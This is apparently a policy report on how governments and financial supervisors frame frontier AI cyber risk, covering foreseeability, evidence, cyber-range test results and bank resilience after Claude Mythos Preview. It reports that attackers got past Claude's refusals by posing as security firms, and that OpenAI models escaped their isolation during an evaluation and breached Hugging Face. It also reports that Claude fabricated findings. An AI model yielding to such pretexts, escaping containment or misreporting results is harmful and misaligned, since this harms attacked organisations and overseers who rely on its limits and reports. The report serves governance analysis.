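# How regulators frame frontier AI risk: public safety, economic resilience and national security

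## How governments describe frontier AI risk, and what they ask

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though each law defines the term differently. Governments mainly describe these models as a threat to public safety, to the economy's ability to keep working, or to national security. Each description, or frame, involves different authorities and legal powers, and affects who has to answer when something goes wrong. That may be the developer (the company that trains and releases a model) or the operator (an organisation, such as a bank or hospital, whose systems could be attacked).

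The frames overlap heavily on software flaws. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found them in every major operating system and web browser, nearly always without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to a group of large technology and finance companies, and to over 40 other organisations that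 build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before similar models spread. The company warned that the fallout "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe.

### One danger, three descriptions

Attacks that use such a model to exploit the same flaw can raise different concerns, depending on the attacker and the target. If a criminal group shuts down a hospital's computers and patients go untreated, the concern is public safety. If an attack stops payments at several banks, officials will worry about economic resilience. If a foreign state attacks a power grid or a military network, the concern is national security.

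In the United States, it is mostly state governments that frame frontier AI risk as a matter of public safety. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Under these laws, developers must explain how they manage severe risks and report what has gone wrong, and they face penalties for violations.

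British financial authorities frame frontier AI as an economic risk. On 15 May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. In the FCA text, they judged that current models already outperform skilled practitioners at hacking, and work faster and at lower cost, and that malicious use threatens firms' soundness, their customers and financial stability. The statement addresses financial firms, as operators, and contains no new rules. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reads it as a signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules, including those on operational resilience, the ability to keep vital services running or restore them quickly. CMS's *BoE/FCA/HMT* (2026) lists areas for action that include governance, vulnerability management, third-party risk, protection and recovery.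 Financial supervisors can back such a statement by examining and disciplining the firms they oversee, but they have no comparable power over a company that only trains AI models.

The national security frame is clearest in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. They may decline, since the order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence or clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the result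 as an expansion of voluntary oversight. For operators, the order mainly offers help, directing federal agencies to ease access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Although national security is the gravest-sounding of the frames, the order places no new duty on developers or operators. Its compulsory parts require federal agencies to strengthen their own defences and the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting criminals who use AI to break into computers.

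Governments frame frontier AI risk in more than one way. The order of June 2026 puts the US Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. In Britain, the UK Treasury co-signed a statement about resilience. Five months later, frontier AI was described in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) as "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power".

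### Where the wording came from

The grouping of security, economy and public safety is older than frontier AI. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would cripple at least one of "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The definition still stands in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*. Congress had in mind sectors such as telecommunications, energy, finance, water and transport. It chose partnership with private owners over compulsion, so the section sets up a centre for modelling and analysis but places no security duty on the companies that run the systems. What counts as critical infrastructure is still disputed, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists defining and identifying these systems among four areas of enduring concern.

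The White House's *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden issued in October 2023, takes its definition of critical infrastructure directly from the 2001 law and uses the same list of harms to define a class of AI models. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large, broadly applicable model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing "a serious risk to" security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. One of the order's examples is the automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, a description that Mythos Preview fit two and a half years later. A model falls under the definition even if its developer has added technical and access measures to stop people from using it for prohibited tasks.

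In the 2023 order, Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed in national defence, to require developers to report their training plans, how they protected the model against theft and the results of their safety tests. Until officials set a more precise threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Developers could therefore choose whether to offer access under Trump, although both orders rest on concern about national security.

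The public safety frame has a separate source in academic and industry writing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which had contributors from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines frontier AI models by their potential to pose "severe risks to public safety". It gives three reasons why such models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and the abilities spread quickly to other models and users. The paper proposes safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licensing. It acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise to serve as law. Still, its proposal to give developers duties before and after release is closer to the state laws than to the British statement to banks.

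"Systemic risk" has different meanings in EU financial regulation and EU AI law. In the EU regulation on financial oversight, it is a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. A run on banks could qualify. In the AI Act, it refers to large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which could include a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A Mythos-class attack on a payment network might be both, so officials who call it a "systemic risk" ought to specify which meaning they intend.

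### Three questions for two parties

However regulators frame the risk, an inquiry after an attack tends to focus on whether the harm was foreseeable, what the party did to prevent it, and what evidence the party can show.

Harm is foreseeable if a careful actor could have anticipated that kind of harm from what was known at the time, even without knowing when it would happen or to whom. Reasonable care means taking the precautions a careful actor would take against foreseeable harm; US courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent. Due diligence means investigating risks and taking precautions, and being able to show evidence of both. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides due diligence into six steps in its guidance for responsible AI: a company builds responsible conduct into its policies, identifies and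 assesses possible harms, stops or reduces them, tracks the results, communicates what it has done, and helps repair the damage. The guidance extends these steps to a company's business relationships, so a developer has to look beyond its own operations and a bank has to consider its software suppliers.

| Question | To a developer | To an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Did tests or published research indicate that the model could find and exploit flaws? | Did public warnings indicate that attackers would soon work faster than the organisation could repair its systems? |
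| What did it do to prevent the harm? | Limits on access, blocking of prohibited requests, monitoring of use, protection of the model against theft | Prompt repair of known flaws, detection of intruders, checks on suppliers, a rehearsed plan for recovery |
| What proves it? | Test results, records of release decisions, reports of misuse, outside assessments | Repair logs, incident reports, results of exercises, findings of supervisors |

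Developers can hardly claim that hacking with AI was unforeseeable. The 2023 order named automated exploitation of security flaws, as did Anderljung and colleagues in a footnote. A regulator also need not wait for a disaster before calling a harm foreseeable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, argued that good evidence includes simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as harms already observed. What operators can be expected to foresee varies more. A British bank would struggle to plead surprise after the statement of May 2026. A small water company may have received no such statement, so it is harder to say what its regulator can fairly expect it to have known.

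The two parties differ more in what they can do to prevent harm, because neither controls the other's systems. Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview but could not install repairs on a hospital's machines. The hospital can install a repair but usually cannot write one for software it bought, and for a zero-day vulnerability there is no repair to install. It can then only limit the damage, which is perhaps why the British authorities, as Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises them, ask for detection, containment and response as well as protection. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that automated discovery of flaws might eventually favour defenders, provided that they fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. That condition is now harder to meet. By 22 May, in an initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that it and about 50 partners had found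 more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that progress was now limited by how quickly these could be verified, disclosed and repaired. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that operators of critical infrastructure also have old equipment, services that must run without a break and few chances to test a change. Even a careful operator may therefore need longer to repair a flaw than an office would.

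In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy AI and users each to secure the systems they control. This is sensible, though OpenAI, as a developer, has an interest in spreading responsibility widely. The rule works less well where control is shared. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator that relies on a vendor's AI assistant for advice during faults. An attacker tampers with a document source that the assistant consults, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired engineer accepts it. They list unclear responsibility between vendor and operator among the reasons for a slow recovery.

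### What counts as proof

The evidence a developer can offer, ranked roughly from weakest to strongest, is the company's own statement, a published framework, test results, an incident record, an independent audit and government testing. The order reflects how much the evidence reveals about what happens inside the company and how far it depends on the company's word.

A statement that a model is safe tells outsiders little beyond the company's position. A published safety framework is better because it sets out in advance which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them, so outsiders can later check whether the company did what it promised. But a framework is still a plan, and it doesn't show that the company followed it. Operators' internal policies have the same limitation. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026)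 interviewed leaders at 27 Australian operators in communications, energy and water. Only one organisation reported no unsanctioned use of AI by staff. The researchers warned that an organisation can look compliant on paper while lacking the records to demonstrate real oversight.

Test results concern the model itself and are only as good as the testers' skill and candour. A weak test can miss an ability that a determined attacker would draw out, and a company can choose which results to publish. An incident record shows how safeguards performed outside the laboratory. OpenAI, for instance, has disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards during an internal hacking evaluation, escaped their isolation and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. A good test score would not outweigh such an incident. A clean record is weaker evidence than a bad one, because it may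 mean only that nobody noticed a problem, and the company usually writes the account. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended a "trust but verify" policy that combines a formal system for reporting harmful events with outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

Independent auditors can establish more about an AI company when they have more access to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system from outside, with limited internal information, and accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but cannot detect concealment. At the next level, auditors spend months repeating some of the company's own tests, interviewing staff and reading records of decisions, so they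 can detect carelessness or selective reporting of favourable results. Only the two highest levels address deliberate deception. They involve years of oversight and eventually continuous verification of computing hardware, and neither was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. Several of the contributors work at organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing, which makes their account of what lower-level audits miss more credible.

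Government testers don't depend on fees from the developer and can draw on classified knowledge of how real attackers work. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, tests models before release under voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It focuses on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. This evidence is strong only for the risks that the testers examine. Classified results may also be of little use to a court, or to a hospital deciding how fast to repair its systems. A months-long audit with access to internal records may reveal more about a company's conduct than a short government test of its model, so the ranking should not be applied mechanically.

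Any of this material can go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case sets out the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which the arguments hold. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety cases from safety frameworks. A framework is a policy for a whole company, while a safety case covers one system and must explain why following the policy makes that system safe enough. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument persuades. Critics in other industries object that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

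## What tests and real attacks had shown about AI and hacking

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the best AI models could barely complete beginner-level hacking exercises in spring 2024, and that none could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. The test results therefore supported the view, in 2024, that AI-driven attacks were a remote prospect for a developer or a bank. By the end of 2025 that view was hard to defend, because attackers had begun using commercial models for most of the work of a break-in.

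### Attacks before Mythos Preview

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

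The attackers got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, so after November 2025 neither Anthropic nor any competitor that had read the report could rely on a model's refusals alone as a barrier. The group used mostly standard, openly available security tools, which meant others could copy the approach without inventing much. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything. Only Anthropic could observe the operation from the inside, and the 80 to 90% figure is its own estimate.

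In the next large case, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, recounts the case from an investigation by the company Gambit Security. The attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both ordinary commercial products. Gambit estimated that Claude Code, which costs about $20 a month at the entry level, carried out 75% of the remote hacking. Claude refused some requests and asked for proof of authorisation, but the attacker found ways around this.

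The attacker in Mexico compromised several of the agencies by hand rather than with AI. AI mainly helped one person make sense of data from hundreds of servers in hours rather than days or weeks. Routine repairs, new passwords or better separation between networks would have closed many of the weaknesses. Different authorities would handle the two cases, since state espionage is a national security matter and the theft of citizens' records is usually one for the police and data protection regulators. Anthropic faced the same problem in both cases, because people were misusing the same product after using prompts to get past its refusals.

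Anthropic found similar evidence in its own records. Crisanto and colleagues report that the company studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and found AI in use at every stage of an attack. Anthropic rated 33% of these users as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the second six months. It concluded that AI was letting less skilled people attempt whole attacks. The percentages cover only people whom Anthropic caught, rated on its own scale, so they don't measure how common misuse was, and better detection of serious offenders could explain part of the rise. Still, Anthropic saw the problem getting worse before it announced a much more capable model.

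### The Mythos Preview announcement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the defenders in Project Glasswing and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that the restriction was welcome but voluntary, and that no regulator could have demanded it. It also notes reports, within weeks of the announcement, that unauthorised users had gained access to the model.

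Defenders had a short head start. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, and it came close to Mythos Preview on several tests. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards against misuse in hacking. Operators outside Glasswing therefore had about two months between the first public warning and the general release of a model in that class.

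### The tests of spring 2026

AISI had two cyber ranges ready for the new models. These are simulated networks in which a model receives an objective and must find and carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" imitates a company, and "Cooling Tower" imitates a power plant, where the attacker has to move from the office computers into the industrial controls. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

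| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Take over a company network and extract protected data | Disrupt the cooling system of a power plant |
| Steps | 32 | 7, each much larger |
| Time a human expert would need | 14 to 20 hours | About 15 hours |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
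| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

No model had completed either range before. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Models from the end of 2025 had completed an average of 34% of the range, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the ESRB, the EU board that monitors risks to the financial system.

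In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for the newer version. The difference between the versions matters for due diligence because a developer that tests an early version and releases a later one has evidence about a different model from the one people will use.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started with network access, which a real attacker must first obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". That description may fit many clinics and local utilities, but the finding is less relevant to banks.

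ExploitGym, a benchmark from academic and industry researchers, tests only whether a model that is told of a software flaw can turn it into a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. It contains 898 known flaws from real software, including the Linux kernel and the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 flaws (17%), GPT-5.5 with 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 15. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the 17% is in one respect too low, because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow the required kind of attack at all. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws. However, the testers had switched off standard protections that a real system would normally have.

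AISI also tracks the longest hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A developer that planned its safeguards around the eight-month estimate would have prepared too slowly.

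### What an attack costs

In July another BIS paper, *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), estimated the cost of such attacks. If a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, as the paper assumed, it would have cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview at the prices of the time, about a fifth as much with other frontier models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap models such as DeepSeek.

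These are prices per attempt, and attempts often fail. If Mythos Preview succeeds six times in ten, as it did on The Last Ones, and failures cost as much as successes, each success costs roughly $8,000 to $17,000. For GPT-5.5, at three successes in ten attempts, the figure is about $3,000 to $7,000. The $50 attack is the least informative estimate, because a cheap model that cannot finish the job has no price per success. Twenty hours of a specialist's time might cost about as much as a Mythos success, so in spring 2026 attackers perhaps benefited less from saving money than from not having to find a willing specialist.

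### Newer models

The spring figures were out of date within months. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the finished model, found that it posed a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

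GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, about two and a half times the spring result, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Results from tests built on old flaws call for caution, because the same article reports that the model scored 100% on a related benchmark, ExploitBench, but 39% when the benchmark used flaws from the previous three months.

The latest official figures come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated research company with stronger security than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6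 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, a small fraction of the cost of an attempt on a much weaker network with Mythos Preview.

The earlier objection about missing defences applies only partly to Zero Energy, which ran automated protection on its machines but still had no security staff and no AI system responding to the intrusion. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, also reports that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details because it worked badly in the simulation, that the software lacked updates from September onwards, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These gaps may explain why GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in AISI's tests but failed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's. The network was also small and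 had none of the forgotten old equipment that makes many real networks easier to enter.

AISI ran the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, so the public could not expect the same results from the released versions. The test is still useful to regulators because it indicates what an attacker would gain by stealing a model or getting around its safeguards, as the attacker in Mexico had already done with Claude's refusals.

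### How much AI changes the risk

According to Crisanto and colleagues, some security specialists think the alarm is overdone because AI mainly saves time on existing methods of attack, while weak authentication and known but unpatched flaws remain the leading causes of breaches. Attackers also still have to choose a target, keep their access and avoid detection.

The breach statistics mostly support them. In its 2026 study of data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of cases and by abusing passwords and other credentials in 13%. These were the leading causes, though together they accounted for 44% of breaches, slightly less than half. Flaws had overtaken credentials for the first time. Organisations were also falling behind on repairs. In 2025 they fully fixed 26% of the flaws that the US agency CISA classed as critical,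 down from 38% a year earlier.

For several months, sceptics could also point out that attacks had not risen in line with the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. Nobody had observed such a rise by late September, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. But on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed this largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Attackers do not report which tools they used, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

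The sceptics have been right about how attackers get in, and the NCSC agrees with them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covers a speech in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the growing danger on "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long". The sceptics' point does not help an operator that has suffered a breach, because harm from a flaw with a known repair is easier to foresee and cheaper to prevent than harm from a zero-day vulnerability. It helps a developer somewhat more, since the developer can argue that the operator's neglect was the main cause.

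Critics also accused Anthropic of using fear to sell its products. One count found that the company had used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026, against 30 for OpenAI, but this doesn't show whether its warnings were exaggerated or justified. The critics' point about evidence was stronger. Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired. It could not safely publish the details, so outsiders at first had to take most of its announcement on trust.

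AISI's tests, the first of which appeared within a week, provided some independent confirmation. In June Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of three to 13 months. The lead was mainly in developing exploits.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one notable organisations, including Glasswing partners, recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but they were also spending far more on the search. The public counts don't adjust for that spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier tools. IAPS's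 *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* nevertheless treats the discovery of unknown flaws as the model's main advance.

The charge that Anthropic's claims are marketing is therefore somewhat convincing for its claims about finding vulnerabilities, but not very convincing for its claims about exploiting them. A developer such as Anthropic that publicly calls its model dangerous, for whatever reason, can't later claim it didn't know about the danger.

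### What was foreseeable, and when

| By | What a careful actor could anticipate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Attackers would use commercial models for most of a break-in and talk them out of refusing | Anthropic's espionage report |
| May 2026 | A model could attack a weakly defended network from start to finish, and turn many known flaws into exploits | AISI's two ranges, ExploitGym |
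| July 2026 | Such attacks were affordable for ordinary criminals, and a model could breach another company's systems during its developer's own test | The BIS estimates, the Hugging Face breach |
| November 2026 | AI-assisted attacks through old, repairable flaws were increasing | The NCSC's warning |
| December 2026 | A model without safeguards could take over a network with good security and no planted weakness | Zero Energy |

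The dates are those on which the evidence became public, so they are a better guide to what operators should have foreseen than to what developers should have. Anthropic knew of the espionage campaign about two months before it published. AISI made its estimate of faster progress internally in February 2026. It was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, weeks before its results reached the organisations that might need to act on them. An authority that asks what a developer should have foreseen would have to look at the company's internal test results and records of misuse, and would often arrive at an earlier date.

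Official warnings have become harder for British operators to overlook. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, warns that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Physical damage to critical infrastructure is the harm with the least evidence, mainly three successful runs against a simulated power plant. Even so, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast in November that the country would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Given these warnings, a British energy or water company that suffers such an attack in 2027 will find it difficult to argue that it was unforeseeable.

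## Financial authorities after Claude Mythos

In April 2026, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of banks to warn them about models such as Claude Mythos Preview. In Britain, an industry group said firms were "prepared". Financial supervisors spent the following months asking firms to back up such assurances. By September, Crisanto and colleagues had listed responses from authorities in ten countries and territories and from the EU.

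### How a cyberattack becomes a financial crisis

A cyberattack on a bank has usually affected only that bank. According to the ESRB, the wider financial system stays stable because attacks seldom succeed, seldom coincide and take a lot of resources to coordinate. Frontier AI could weaken all three protections.

Banks depend on the delay between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the software's maker privately, and often allow 90 days for a repair before they publish. After publication, attackers used to need more time to write working code and adapt it to a target. The ESRB expects frontier models to cut the time available for repairs from weeks to hours. A repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. If they can do this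 faster than a bank can test and install the update, even a diligent bank will be exposed for a while.

The number of flaws that models find adds to the problem. Banks normally assess each flaw separately, repair the most dangerous ones first and leave minor ones for later. This works while critical flaws are scarce. When models find many at once, staff have to choose which critical flaws to leave open to attack, and an attacker may combine several minor flaws that the bank has not yet repaired.

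Shared technology lets an attacker use one flaw against many firms. Banks run similar operating systems, open-source components and cloud services, so dozens of them may have the same weakness at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes the scale of such attacks as a greater threat to financial stability than any new type of attack. A bank may not know which technology it shares with others. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) points out that the register may miss the suppliers' own suppliers, and that some firms are exempt from keeping one.

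If attackers reach a payment system or a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade and guarantees it, even healthy banks get into trouble. A bank that isn't paid what it is owed may be unable to pay others, and it often has no other system to switch to. Adrian and colleagues cite two technical failures, in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025, as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets.

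The trouble becomes a crisis when people lose confidence. Customers who can't see their balance, or no longer believe it, may move their money, and heavy withdrawals can cause a bank to fail even if it was never attacked. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* describes the worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on hard drives in the financial system. Restoring the systems could take years, and doubts about account records could set off mass withdrawals.

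The evidence is weaker for the later stages of this account. Tests support the claim that attacks are getting faster, and software failures have hit many companies at once, but a bank run caused by an AI-assisted attack is still hypothetical.

### An attack on Europe's payment systems

An appendix to the ESRB's July report describes three hypothetical scenarios without estimating how likely they are. In the most severe, a hostile state obtains a fully working frontier model. Intelligence agencies learn of this and expect the model to leak more widely within months. They wrongly conclude that the state will use it mainly against the defence industry, energy companies and water plants.

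The state instead searches for flaws in the systems that handle Europe's payments, clearing and settlement (the final exchange of money and securities). It gains access to some of them and prepares a disinformation campaign to frighten the public. The operators notice some intrusions but miss the more sophisticated ones. They have no comparable model to defend themselves with, and EU institutions have no common system for sharing signs of an attack.

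When the state can no longer hide what it is doing, it attacks early with whatever access it has. The operators' backup arrangements can't cope with so many simultaneous failures, and the disinformation campaign starts while services are down. The state then leaks the model to criminals and activist hackers, who attack other firms and add to the disruption. The ESRB describes the result as severe short- and long-term damage to the EU's financial sector.

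Banks and payment operators could have interrupted these events only by finding the intruders sooner or recovering faster. The model's developer and the developer's government were responsible for keeping the attacking state from getting the model. Intelligence agencies made the wrong forecast, and public authorities had failed to set up a way to share warnings. The state's attack is a national security matter, but it causes an economic crisis, and financial supervisors could do only part of the work of preventing that crisis. The assumption that Europeans have no comparable model is now less realistic, since they regained access to Anthropic's best models in July after losing it for a few weeks.

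### Appeals to governments

In August, Andrew Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 countries as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, called frontier AI "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective", according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*. He wanted financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several companies or at a shared supplier. He also wanted them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines because what is left on the old ones can't be trusted.

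Bailey also called on governments to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of AI models as a priority, according to a summary by the FSB (2026). Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported his view that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. The FSB has no power over AI companies and said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate. It appealed to governments to act on developers, while its requests to banks covered things that national supervisors could already examine.

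Adrian and colleagues give an economic reason for governments to intervene. A bank pays for its own losses after an attack but not for all the harm its failure does to others, so it may spend too little on security. A developer is in a similar position, because attackers who misuse its model do most of their damage to other companies. The IMF note says that frontier AI governance is largely voluntary and led by developers, and that this is no substitute for internationally coordinated oversight.

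The note also warns supervisors against relying on developers' test scores. Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a standard hacking test, so that test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. The note raises concerns about poorer countries, which use much of the same software as rich ones but have fewer specialists and often depend on small suppliers that are slow to issue fixes. It expresses doubt that limiting access to a few models would protect anyone for long. It therefore mainly recommends that defenders divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, prepare to recover quickly, and use AI to respond at the speed of the attack.

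### What supervisors ask of firms

The detailed requests come from supervisors and cover what directors know, how fast a firm fixes flaws, how well it controls its suppliers and whether it has practised recovering.

| Area | What a firm should be able to do | What could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Board knowledge | Understand the threat well enough to challenge executives, set budgets and decide in advance who may shut systems down | Crisis exercises, tested lines of decision, investments or risk limits that changed because of frontier AI |
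| Patching speed | Find, rank, test and install repairs faster and in greater numbers | Repair times within limits the firm has set, records that flaws were closed |
| Supplier control | Know which suppliers and software support vital services, and what happens if one fails | Maps of dependencies, clear contracts, tested fallback arrangements |
| Tested recovery | Contain an intruder and restore services quickly, even when several systems fail | Successful restoration from backups, results of realistic exercises |

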